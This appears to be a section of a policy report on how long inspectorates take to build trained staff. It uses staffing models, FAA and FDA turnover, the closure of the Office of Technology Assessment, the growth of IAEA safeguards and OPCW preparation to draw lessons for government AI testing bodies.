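Halving the training time gets the inspectorate past its target in year 5 instead of year 6, while doubling the leaving rate delays this to year 8.

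Faster training helps most at the beginning, when it gives the inspectorate 68 people instead of 18. Retention matters more later because it limits how large the staff can get. Numbers stop growing once as many people leave as qualify. With 50 people qualifying each year, that happens at 500 inspectors if 10% leave annually, 250 if 20% leave, and 200 if 25% leave. At the 25% rate, the inspectorate could not keep its staff above its target, however short the training.

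Both leaving rates in the table are realistic. The FAA hired 338 safety inspectors in fiscal 2025 and lost 424, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* gives a headcount of 4,086, so about 10% left. Turnover in the FDA's main pool of drug investigators was 22% in both fiscal 2022 and 2023. At that rate, the invented inspectorate would not pass 200 until year 10. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators for this pool of about 230 posts and lost 105, so the pool did not grow.

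The rate at which staff leave can rise quickly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and examines banks, lost about 20% of its staff in 2025, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The agency's inspector general warned that it might struggle to complete that year's legally required examinations, according to Banking Dive.

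The model counts trainees only when they qualify, and some leave before then, so an institution has to hire more than 50 people a year to get 50 inspectors a year. About 43% of the beginners who entered the FAA's academy between fiscal 2017 and 2022 were no longer air traffic controllers or trainees by 2024. If the hypothetical inspectorate lost that share during training, it would have to hire 88 people a year.

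These losses can offset most new hiring. The FAA plans to hire at least 8,900 air traffic controllers through 2028 (FAA 2025), but it expects to lose more than 6,800 over the same period, according to Flying's *FAA ATC Workforce Plan Highlights Challenges in Ending Shortage*. Of the roughly 2,000 people gained, only about 1,000 would be fully certified or training at a new facility after a transfer. The FAA is short 3,000 to 3,500 certified controllers.

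### How many trainees each inspector can supervise

The example so far assumes that a few experienced inspectors can train any number of recruits. In year 2, however, 18 inspectors would have 50 trainees to look after. Suppose the second year of training is supervised work and each inspector can supervise only one trainee at a time. Then 18 trainees qualify at the end of year 2 and 34 at the end of year 3, and the inspectorate can train the full 50 only from year 4. It passes 200 inspectors in year 7, or in year 9 if each trainee takes up two inspectors' time.

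Supervising trainees also takes experienced people away from inspections. In May 2024, about 63% of the FDA's drug investigators had joined the agency within the previous five years. Officials told GAO that new investigators completed fewer inspections and that training them made senior investigators less efficient. Partly for these reasons, the FDA carried out 36% fewer drug inspections in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2019. More investigators would help eventually, but the agency would first need time and more senior staff to train them.

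The FAA has the same difficulty. Working controllers have to oversee parts of the academy's training, and facilities that are already short of controllers may not want to release them. When the agency was planning to train 17,000 controllers by 2017, an inspector general urged it not to send facilities more trainees than they could take, according to AVweb's *Federal Report Critiques ATC Training, Congress Investigates*.

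The FAA has approved nine colleges to teach the academy's part of the training, and their graduates can go directly to a facility. This relieves the academy but adds trainees at the facilities, where experienced controllers still have to supervise them. An institution can also ease the problem by training a founding group before it has any inspections to do, as the chemical weapons inspectorate did.

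### What higher pay and faster hiring can do

Governments often give agencies special authority to skip parts of the normal hiring process or pay more than the standard scale. In December 2018 the FAA began making job offers on the spot, for example at recruitment events, and offering some new inspectors 5% more than the market median salary. It hired 54 more inspectors in the affected specialties over the next 17 months than in the previous 16. Officials expected to meet their overall staffing target in fiscal 2020 for the first time in five years.

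The FAA introduced on-the-spot offers and higher starting pay at the same time, so it is hard to tell which helped more. Neither shortened the training. The agency was still using both in fiscal 2025, when it lost more inspectors than it hired.

Bonuses can help retain inspectors if they require a commitment to stay. The FAA now offers some new inspectors $25,000 to work in places where it struggles to fill posts, in return for three years' service. If they qualify after a year, the agency gets at least two years of independent work from them.

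Special pay can also move a shortage from one office to another. The FDA first used its higher pay scale mainly for staff who reviewed medical products, and some investigators left for those jobs. In fiscal 2022 it began extending the scale to investigators, but their maximum salaries rose by only 2% to 7% and their minimum salaries stayed the same. Investigators who got a raise by moving to another FDA centre gained 30% on average.

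Pay was only part of the problem, since at least 42% of those who moved to other centres did so for the same salary. FDA officials thought travel was the biggest cause of departures. Investigators spent between 25% and 75% of their time travelling, and one was in transit for 41 hours on the way to an inspection in China. The FDA had not drawn up a plan to reduce travel because less travel would have meant fewer inspections. But 61% of those who left the main pool stayed within the FDA, so the agency kept some of their expertise.

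Governments compete with private companies for AI evaluators. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee that it was hard to recruit people to government, and harder still to recruit experts in testing AI models, who could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He was speaking about the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and since renamed CAISSI.

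The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. If, for illustration, each evaluator cost $400,000 including overheads, that budget would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Matching private salaries would mean hiring fewer people unless the budget also grew. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre $20 million a year, thought it would eventually need closer to $100 million.

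Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, pays its technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salaries, according to AISI's *Careers*. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, so it has far more candidates. But some jobs need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. An expert who has just arrived from abroad would usually have to wait that long for those jobs, whatever the salary.

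### Secondments and short tours of duty

Kratsios's answer to the pay gap was to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. A *secondment* is a similar arrangement in which the person is on loan from another employer. Congress let the President lend Army officers to the early aviation regulator in this way, and AISI also uses secondments. Both arrangements make a lower salary easier to accept, or avoid the need for one, because the person does not give up a career elsewhere.

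Turnover takes more from an inspectorate when training fills more of each inspector's stay. An inspector who needs a year to qualify and leaves after two does only one year of independent work, compared with 21 months if training takes three months. An FDA drug investigator on a two-year tour might leave before being allowed to inspect a foreign factory alone.

Short tours also require constant recruitment. An institution with 200 people on two-year tours replaces about 100 of them every year. If its staff were permanent and 10% left each year, it would replace only 20. Short tours therefore work better for specialists who already know most of the job than for inspectors who have to learn it from the beginning.

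Tours could make it harder for staff to become too close to the companies they oversee, but they may also create a conflict of interest if an evaluator hopes to work next for a company whose models he or she is testing. Bank regulators can limit such closeness without losing experienced staff by rotating supervisors between banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency move certain bank supervisors to different assignments every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. GAO warned that the FDIC's failure to require this for some case managers could compromise their independence.

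### Whether experts arrive ready to work

An institution could try to avoid most training by hiring people who already have the skills. The FAA does this with air traffic controllers who have worked for the military or at privately run towers. They skip the aptitude test and the academy, which saves months, but they still need medical and security clearance and training at their new facility.

The FAA has little control over the supply of controllers trained by other organisations. Their share of new controller trainees fell from 37% in fiscal 2019 to 20% in fiscal 2023, mainly because fewer controllers were leaving defence jobs. An AI testing body that hires from a handful of companies and laboratories could run short of recruits in the same way, particularly if several governments expand their testing bodies at once.

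Experience does not necessarily prepare people to regulate. The FAA expects its safety inspectors to have significant experience, and its aviation safety staff are 46 on average when they join. They still need about a year before they can work alone. The NRC can waive further training for experienced people, but only after a manager has reviewed their knowledge.

Experienced inspectors also need new training when the technology changes. FAA managers found that some inspectors could not properly inspect agricultural businesses that used drones, because they did not know how to apply the existing rules to them. The FAA's training staff generally wait for a new regulation to become final before deciding whether it needs a new course. If an AI regulator also waited for final rules before planning training, its evaluators could fall behind the models they were testing.

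Evaluators hired from AI companies can probably start useful technical work within weeks or months, once they have any clearances they need. They already know how to design tests and run models, which would take a newcomer much longer to learn. But a body that can block a model's release needs staff who also know how to use its legal powers, protect confidential information and gather evidence that will stand up in court. Few people will have learned this at an AI company, so voluntary testing bodies should start teaching it before they gain the power to block releases.

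## Loss and rebuilding of technical staff after the Office of Technology Assessment

The hypothetical inspectorate in the previous section loses its staff gradually, but a legislature can also dismiss an entire technical staff at once. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had advised members on new technologies for two decades. Congress did not have another science and technology team of that size until the 2020s. The OTA never regulated anything, but it needed the same kind of scarce specialists as a regulator.

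### How the Office worked

In the 1960s members of Congress complained that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. *Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) reports that Representative Emilio Daddario began proposing a technology assessment agency in 1967. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in October 1972, as its distrust of the White House grew, and told it to give early warning of a technology's likely benefits and harms. The Office opened in early 1974 with Daddario as director. It published one of its first reports, on materials policy, that August, 22 months after Congress created it.

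A study usually began when a committee's chairman requested it with the agreement of the senior minority member. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, had to approve the request. A small team then wrote the report with help from contractors, reviewers and an advisory panel that included people on different sides of the issue. The Office consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Its reports set out policy options without recommending one. In its mature years, the Office published 20 to 30 reports annually, each costing around $500,000. A report could take 18 months or more.

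In 1983, for example, a committee asked the Office about polygraphs, or lie detectors. The law barred the Office from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff reviewed existing research. They found no scientific basis for using polygraphs to screen employees for security, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of them. Keiper gives the Office's report much of the credit. An AI testing body could not rely on existing research in this way, because it has to run its own tests on models that nobody has studied yet.

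The Office needed several years to earn the trust of members of Congress. Some board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 its director, Daddario, resigned amid claims, which he denied, that Senator Edward Kennedy had forced him out. The next director, Russell Peterson, ended these political appointments even though a senator threatened to halve his budget. The Office's best period began under Peterson's successor in 1979, more than six years after it received its mandate.

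### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government, and the Office closed less than a year later. The closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated all 200 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* says that Congress had capped the permanent staff at 143, and suggests that the higher staff counts from the 1990s may include contractors.

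The Office nearly survived in a smaller form. Sternberg reported in *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides* that the House narrowly voted to cut the Office's budget by about a third and move it into the Library of Congress. Senate appropriators rejected the plan because they thought the merger would harm the Congressional Research Service, the Library's policy research arm. The final law provided only enough money to close the Office.

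Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the Office of Technology Assessment's budget, argued that the office duplicated other agencies' work. He admitted that it had done a good job and employed "good, solid professionals", but thought the Congressional Research Service, GAO and the National Academies could take over any essential work. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that the office's reports had too often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions.

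Some Republicans also thought the Office was partisan. Their suspicions grew in 1984, when the Office published a background paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's planned missile shield. A contractor had written the paper without the usual advisory panel. Experts from the missile programme and the Los Alamos laboratory questioned its accuracy, while three reviewers chosen by the Office's director commended it. The Heritage Foundation accused some staff of trying to discredit the missile shield, although it praised the Office's independence and quality controls.

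These complaints were all old by 1995. *The Political Economy of Expertise* (Cato Unbound, 2019) reports that Senator Jim Sasser had raised duplication and poor quality in 1979, but that by 1991 a joint project of two Washington think tanks had found that members of both parties considered the Office highly credible. Bimber (1998), in *The Death of an Agency*, argues that Congress chose to close the Office because it had a tiny budget, little political visibility and no constituency to defend it. He says this let the new majority look thrifty without confronting powerful interests.

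Bimber's account explains the timing better than the critics' account, since the Office had survived the same criticisms for more than 15 years. The suspicion of bias probably mattered more after the Office closed. Keiper considered it the main reason Republicans opposed bringing the Office back.

### Rebuilding at GAO

Events after the Office closed are evidence against Packard's claim that other agencies could easily do its work. Congress asked the National Academies for more studies at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Congressional Research Service mostly answers questions within hours, days or weeks, and in 1999 it dispersed many of its science analysts among other units. GAO published its first technology assessment in November 2002, seven years after the closure.

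This was a pilot study of biometrics for border security, for which Congress had set aside up to $500,000. GAO consulted 35 outside experts and finished five months after the deadline. Funding remained small and irregular. For fiscal 2005, GAO asked for $545,000 to hire four people and produce one assessment a year. The House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a dedicated centre. GAO published no technology assessments from 2006 to 2009 or from 2012 to 2014. By the end of 2019 it had completed 16, fewer than the Office of Technology Assessment published in a single year.

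Supporters kept trying to revive the Office. Representative Rush Holt's 2001 bill would have given it $20 million a year and had 87 cosponsors, but it never left committee. In 2016 the House rejected a $2.5 million restart by 223 votes to 179. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out. Small sums can be enough to restart an agency. Congress also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States in 1995, then revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

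GAO's main expansion began in 2018, when Congress told it to plan a more prominent science and technology office. GAO created its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019, drawing on existing staff. It planned to spend $15 million expanding the team in 2020, according to Nextgov's *GAO Will Pour $15 Million Into New Tech Assessment Office in 2020* (2019). The House's plan to rescue the Office of Technology Assessment would have cost about the same each year, but inflation had since cut the value of the money by about a third.

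The table combines GAO's original plan with its later updates, including GAO (2022) and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025):

| Date | Staff | Output since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | 49 | – |
| End of fiscal 2019 | 70 (planned) | – |
| September 2022 | – | 46 technology assessments and short explainers; 28 audit reports |
| Early 2025 | 175 (projected for the year) | 32 technology assessments; 53 two-page explainers |

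The National Academy of Public Administration reviewed Congress's scientific advice in October 2019. It found that Congress needed more expertise while "nearly every" measure of its capacity was getting worse. Committee staff, for example, fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser. It did not evaluate restoring the Office of Technology Assessment, because Congress had declined to restore it for almost 25 years.

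By headcount, GAO has replaced the technical staff that Congress lost. It can also help Congress faster than the Office could with its long studies. In 2024 the team gave more than 90 technical consultations, some of them within a day, and it can produce a two-page explainer in three months. It published only six technology assessments that year, but comparing its output with the Office's is a little unfair, because many of the team's staff audit federal programmes, which the Office did not do. GAO's 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine listed 11 policy options, although some critics had doubted that an agency of auditors would offer Congress any.

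GAO now says it has substantially closed the gaps the Academy found. That is GAO's judgement of its own work, and Congress still has far fewer long studies to draw on than in the early 1990s.

Recruitment took up only a small part of the 30 years between the Office's closure and GAO's team of 175. Congress took 23 years to decide on a major expansion, and GAO then needed at most seven to exceed the old Office's staff cap. Better hiring rules would have made little difference during those 23 years, because GAO had money for only a few posts.

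### The federal cuts of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration began a rapid reorganisation of federal science under Elon Musk and dismissed thousands of employees. Many others resigned or retired. The losses varied widely between bodies:

| Body | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Licenses and inspects reactors | Staff down 16% from July 2024 to June 2026 |
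| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Examines banks | Staff down about 20% in 2025 |
| FAA safety inspectors | Oversee airlines and other operators | 338 hired and 424 lost in fiscal 2025 |
| Office of Net Assessment | Studies long-term military trends for the Pentagon | Closed in 2025, then restored with a smaller budget |
| Office of Educational Technology | Advised on technology in schools | Staff laid off in 2025 |

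The two advisory offices closed, at least for a time, while the regulators shrank but stayed open. Five bodies are too few to establish a general rule, but the difference makes sense. Utilities need the NRC's permits, and the law requires regular bank examinations. The Pentagon can operate without studies of military trends, and Congress could pass bills without reports from the Office of Technology Assessment.

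A regulator can lose its expertise even if it stays open. The NRC has lost 480 posts since July 2024. At its recent pace of 59 recruits in 16 months, it would need almost 11 years to refill them, even if nobody else left. Hiring in 2026 did little to reverse the losses, and the White House was proposing further cuts.

### Survival as part of readiness

A government that builds a testing body early also has to keep it open until the danger arrives. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that politicians close the hypothetical testing body from the first section. The chance that it is still open after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reducing the yearly risk to 2% raises this to 82%. If the body closes, rebuilding it takes another 57 months on the earlier assumptions, plus the time politicians take to decide to rebuild it.

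The best protection against losing technical staff seems to be a legal duty that people outside the agency depend on. Drug companies need the FDA's approval before they can sell a medicine, so they have reason to complain if it loses reviewers. The drug fee law added a financial safeguard by letting the FDA collect fees only if it kept up its public spending on reviews. The Office of Technology Assessment had neither protection. Its bipartisan board was supposed to keep it neutral, but it also meant the Office worked mainly for a small group of senior members of Congress.

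GAO's team is protected differently because it belongs to a much larger agency. Closing it would save little money, and no one could claim credit for abolishing an agency. The team also serves many more members of Congress, and its staff regularly meet with committees and new members. However, as of 2020 Congress had never given GAO specific legal authority for technology assessment, so a change in spending priorities could shrink the team without any change in the law.

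A statute alone offers little protection either. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so the Office of Technology Assessment still had a legal mandate 25 years after it lost its last employee. Reopening it under that mandate would save the time needed to pass a new law, but Congress would still have to appoint a board, the board would have to choose a director, and the director would have to find offices and hire analysts.

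The US government's AI testing centre has several of the weaknesses that made the Office easy to close. Its $10 million budget is less than half of the Office's final budget, even before adjusting for inflation, and no federal law makes the release of a model depend on its tests. A law that did so would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would also give companies that wanted to avoid the tests more reason to lobby against the centre.

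## How the International Atomic Energy Agency became able to inspect

An international inspectorate needs permission from each country it wants to enter, whereas Congress gave the FDA power over every drug company in the United States by passing a law. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model in proposals for an international AI inspectorate, carried out its first inspection more than eight years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. It had no access to most of Western Europe's nuclear industry until the late 1970s.

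The IAEA calls its system of accounting and inspection *safeguards*. The aim is to detect whether a country has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The agency's board of governors, which represents member states, extended the system in stages:

| Approved | What inspectors could check | Who had to consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | One Japanese research reactor and its fuel | Japan |
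| 1961 | Reactors below 100 megawatts of heat | Each state, for each reactor or supply |
| 1964 | Reactors of any size | The same |
| 1965–68 | Also plants that reprocess spent fuel or make new fuel | The same, often under pressure from a supplier |
| 1971 | All nuclear material in peaceful use | Each state, as a duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1997 | Also research, equipment makers and signs of hidden work | Each state, voluntarily |

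### An inspectorate with nothing to inspect

Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute took effect on 29 July 1957, according to the official chronology *Years in Review* (Wedekind 1997). A preparatory commission had started work in February 1957, but its programme for the agency barely mentioned safeguards. Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that governments disagreed too much for anyone to predict what the inspectors would have to do. Fischer helped negotiate the statute and later became a senior IAEA official, so he knew the agency well but was not a neutral judge of it.

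In 1958 the agency lost its most promising inspection work. Six Western European countries were planning large-scale nuclear power with American help, and the United States agreed that their own organisation, Euratom, would do the inspecting. The American governor on the IAEA's board warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but the State Department cared more about uniting Western Europe and tying West Germany to it.

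The deal also removed the Soviet Union's main reason to support the IAEA, which was to keep watch on West Germany. Soviet delegates sided with India, which distrusted international controls on its young nuclear programme. Fischer (2007) recalls that the Soviet delegates compared safeguards to a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency not set up a safeguards division for the time being, but the board rejected the idea by 17 votes to 6.

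A year later the division had five professionals, two secretaries, no inspectors and no facilities to inspect, according to *IAEA safeguards* by Grumm, who later ran the department. Carlos Büchler, who joined in July 1959, writes in the IAEA's memoir collection *International Atomic Energy Agency* that only one of the five had direct experience of accounting for nuclear material. A senior colleague once declared that an implosion bomb could not work because metals are incompressible, although the United States had dropped one on Nagasaki 14 years earlier.

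### The first inspections

Japan and Canada tried to break the deadlock with a test case. Japan asked the agency for three tons of uranium for a research reactor, and Canada offered to supply the uranium for one dollar. In January 1959, after several days of argument, the board approved safeguards for the reactor by 16 votes to 2. Japan then obtained an exemption for the uranium, so the agency gained no inspection experience.

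The board approved its first general rules in January 1961 and a separate document on inspectors that June. A government could reject any inspector the agency proposed. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, including the inspectors' names and what they wanted to see. The government could also choose their route through the country and have its own officials accompany them. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of letting foreigners into their most advanced laboratories and factories, especially when the nuclear powers were exempt.

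The first inspection took place in Norway in February 1962. Norway wanted an exemption for a small reactor called Nora, and the agency insisted on first confirming that its power was below the limit of 3 megawatts. Büchler and his director confirmed this easily, and nobody inspected Nora again. Büchler, who was there, gives the year as 1962, as do Grumm and Fischer, but Wedekind's chronology gives 1961.

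The agency learned more at four reactors that the United States offered for training from June 1962. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which already inspected the material it had supplied to other countries, taught the IAEA how to account for nuclear material, audit records and take inventories. The agency covered no installations at the end of 1961, but by the end of 1963 it had eight agreements covering about 24, according to Büchler's IAEA memoir.

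### What released the agency

Most of the world's nuclear trade still bypassed the IAEA. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, and at first it checked compliance itself. The agency was also not needed as a supplier. Fischer points out in *Looking back* that by 1957 nuclear material was plentiful and competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined.

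In June 1963 the Soviet Union surprised the agency's board by voting for wider safeguards. Its governor said his country had always considered them the agency's most important task. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union had fallen out with China after helping it towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. This is plausible, though the Soviet Union could not yet be sure that IAEA inspectors would ever work in West Germany.

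The United States also decided that new and amended cooperation agreements, except those with Euratom, would transfer inspections to the IAEA. Every partner except Japan objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA might send nationals of hostile countries. They gave in because they still needed American supplies. Between June 1964 and June 1970, the number of states with agreements rose from 11 to 32 and the number of reactors covered from 36 to 78.

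### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The IAEA divides a plant into *material balance areas*, zones in which it is possible to measure everything that enters and leaves. For each area:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and known losses

material unaccounted for = expected stock − measured stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. It should have 60 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 58 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have stolen it, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

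The operator keeps the records and the state reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors then have several ways to check:

- *Records.* They compare the plant's books with the state's reports.
- *Measurements.* They count items, test them with radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory near Vienna.
- *Seals.* They put tamper-resistant seals on stored material, so that nobody can open it unnoticed between visits. In 1986 the agency removed and verified more than 10,000.
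- *Cameras.* Automatic cameras record what happens while the inspectors are away. The agency had more than 325 camera and television systems in use in 1986.

The agency assumes that a country needs about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium for its first bomb. It calls each amount a *significant quantity* and tries to detect the loss of that much.

Counting fuel assemblies is fairly easy, but measuring plutonium in a liquid or powder is much harder. In 1967 ten inspectors followed ten tons of spent fuel through a reprocessing plant in New York State and could account for all but 0.3% of the material. This was a good result for a test, but at a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.3% would be 24 kg, enough for three bombs. More inspectors could not remove that uncertainty without better instruments.

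### Inspecting whole countries

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined it promised not to acquire any and to put all their peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The first members had to start negotiating an agreement with the IAEA within 180 days and finish within another 18 months.

Experts had been working since 1967 on methods for inspecting a country's whole nuclear industry, and IAEA staff had practised negotiating a draft agreement with Finland. A committee of 48 states then produced a model agreement in about nine months, and the agency's board approved it in 1971.

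The speed required a compromise on access. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries worried about espionage by competitors, and they resented the exemption for countries that already had nuclear weapons. Inspectors on routine visits could therefore go only to agreed "strategic points" in facilities the government had declared. The IAEA could request a *special inspection* elsewhere if it thought a state's information was inadequate, but it did not use this power at an undeclared site before the Gulf War.

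Getting the largest nuclear industries into the inspection system took most of the 1970s. Euratom signed its agreement with the Agency in 1973, its members ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and the agreement took effect in February 1977. Euratom and the Agency were still settling details about important plants in March 1979. Japan's agreement took effect in December 1977.

The table uses Grumm's figures:

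| | 1959 | 1970 | 1980 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 0 | 40 | 120 | 190 |
| All safeguards staff | 7 | 70 | 270 | 440 |
| Main facilities covered | 0 | 84 | 410 | 485 |
| Plutonium covered (tonnes) | 0 | 1 | 80 | 158 |
| Safeguards budget | none of its own | $1 million | $18 million | $38 million |
| Share of IAEA budget | – | 10% | 24% | 35% |

During the 1970s the number of facilities grew almost fivefold while the number of inspectors only tripled. Grumm admits that for a while hiring and training could not keep up. The agency had held its first training course for inspectors only in 1969, seven years after the Norwegian inspection. It caught up somewhat in the 1980s, but budget limits halted the department's growth before it reached the size its managers thought necessary. The average number of inspections per inspector also rose, from about 4 in 1970 to 11 in 1986, although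 these figures don't account for differences in the length of visits and the size of teams.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1972. In the years before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad about twice a year to check its reactor fuel.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the IAEA to find and dismantle any nuclear weapons programme there. UN special inspectors dealt with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq had to let both groups go anywhere without notice. In June, IAEA inspectors saw Iraqis driving away lorries loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. By October they had uncovered three secret enrichment programmes and an effort to design a bomb. The work had apparently begun in 1981 and employed many thousands of people.

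The inspectors found all the declared bomb-usable material untouched. The accounting had worked, but it could not reveal activities that used no declared material. Part of the secret programme was at Tuwaitha itself, behind a high earth bank that hid it from visitors to the reactors. Inspectors eventually found the programme with help from an Iraqi defector and from the United States, which told them where to look.

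The checks on declared fuel also had a weakness, because the IAEA set the number of visits for each reactor separately. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium split between two reactors, neither of which held a significant quantity on its own. Documents that emerged in 1995 showed that Iraq had planned to seize all the fuel just after an inspection and make one bomb. Counting the fuel together would have meant at least four visits a year, cutting the longest gap between them from six months to three.

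It is uncertain how close Iraq came to building a nuclear weapon. The head of the UN special inspectors estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear powers studied the captured documents in 1992 and reportedly concluded that a crude weapon was at least three years away.

### The Additional Protocol

In July 1991 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the board that finding secret programmes required information about suspicious sites, the right to visit them at short notice, and the support of the Security Council. The agency already had the right to visit, through special inspections, and soon tried to use it in North Korea, which refused. Fischer argues that such a refusal is incriminating in itself, but the Security Council reacted more hesitantly than it had to Iraq. The IAEA cannot force its way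 in or punish a violator, as the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes in its review of a history of the agency.

The agency began a broader reform in 1993, and its board approved the resulting *Additional Protocol* in May 1997. A state that accepts it has to report on its nuclear research, its uranium mines and waste, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a declared nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice. They can also visit other locations and take environmental samples, which may contain traces of secret nuclear work.

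The reform took six years from the discovery in Iraq to the board's vote, and each country then had to decide for itself whether to adopt the protocol. By 2018, more than two decades after the vote, the IAEA was applying safeguards in 182 states, and the protocol was in force in 129 of them. The other 53 still had only the older, narrower agreements, and a country planning a secret programme has an obvious reason not to adopt the protocol.

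### Whether the agency was slow

Fischer's *Looking back* presents each stage of the IAEA's development as a product of its time. This is convincing for the first decade, since a hundred trained inspectors in 1959 would have had nothing to inspect. The workload jumped when the Soviet Union changed its mind, when the United States handed over its inspections, and when Euratom and Japan accepted the treaty. The agency controlled none of these decisions.

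Euratom's founding treaty dates from 1957, the year the IAEA opened, but Euratom was applying safeguards while the IAEA was still arguing about the rules. Agreement was easier for Euratom because it had only six members, who were allies and wanted American fuel. Its earlier start shows how much political agreement matters, and is weak evidence about the competence of the IAEA's staff.

The agency's record after 1970 is harder to defend. It knew that Euratom's and Japan's plants were likely to come under its safeguards, and it was still short of trained people when they did. Member states controlled the budget, so they share the blame. The agency's failure to look beyond declared sites lasted longer and had worse consequences. Governments had insisted on narrow routine access, but the agency had the power to request special inspections and didn't try to use it for two decades. It also lacked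 intelligence about where to look, which governments were reluctant to share before 1991.

### The five dates

| Date | Nuclear safeguards | Time since mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 8 December 1953, Eisenhower's speech | – |
| Mandate | 29 July 1957, the IAEA's statute | – |
| First operation | February 1962, the inspection in Norway | 4½ years |
| Working scale | About 1985, for declared material | about 28 years |
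| First correction | May 1997, the Additional Protocol | almost 40 years |

The 1985 date is a judgement. Grumm says most of the early problems were over by then, and that year's NPT review conference praised the agency's work. One could also argue for about 1970, when 40 inspectors were visiting nearly all the plants the agency covered, but they could no longer do so once the treaty placed whole national industries under inspection. No date seems justified for undeclared facilities, because the IAEA still has few ways to search for them in states that have not accepted the protocol.

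## How chemical weapons inspectors were trained before the treaty took effect

A treaty usually takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it, and governments can use that time to build the organisation that will enforce it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had more than four years to prepare. It began its first inspection 33 days after its treaty took effect, while the IAEA took four and a half years.

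### The negotiations, 1968 to 1992

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the negotiations from 1968, when the Vietnam War had put chemical weapons back on the UN's agenda. The negotiators soon decided to deal with biological weapons first, because many people thought these had little military use. The biological weapons treaty was ready to sign in 1972 but had no means of verification.

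Governments continued to disagree sharply about how to verify a ban on chemical weapons, and agreed on the basic structure of a treaty only in 1984. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and test verification methods, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). The threat of chemical attack in the Gulf War then helped negotiators finish the treaty in September 1992. The treaty specified which sites inspectors could visit and set deadlines for many of the visits, so the OPCW started with a much clearer job than the IAEA had.

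### Hiring for an unknown date

Governments set up a preparatory commission on 13 January 1993, the day the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and the commission first met that February. The Convention would take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, but no earlier than January 1995, and nobody knew when the 65th ratification would come.

The OPCW Preparatory Commission divided its work into two phases, according to its *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997). In the first, a core staff of up to 123 wrote procedures, chose equipment and planned the training. The second would begin with the 65th ratification, add 106 posts and last 180 days. This meant the commission didn't have to pay the larger staff until it knew when the treaty would take effect.

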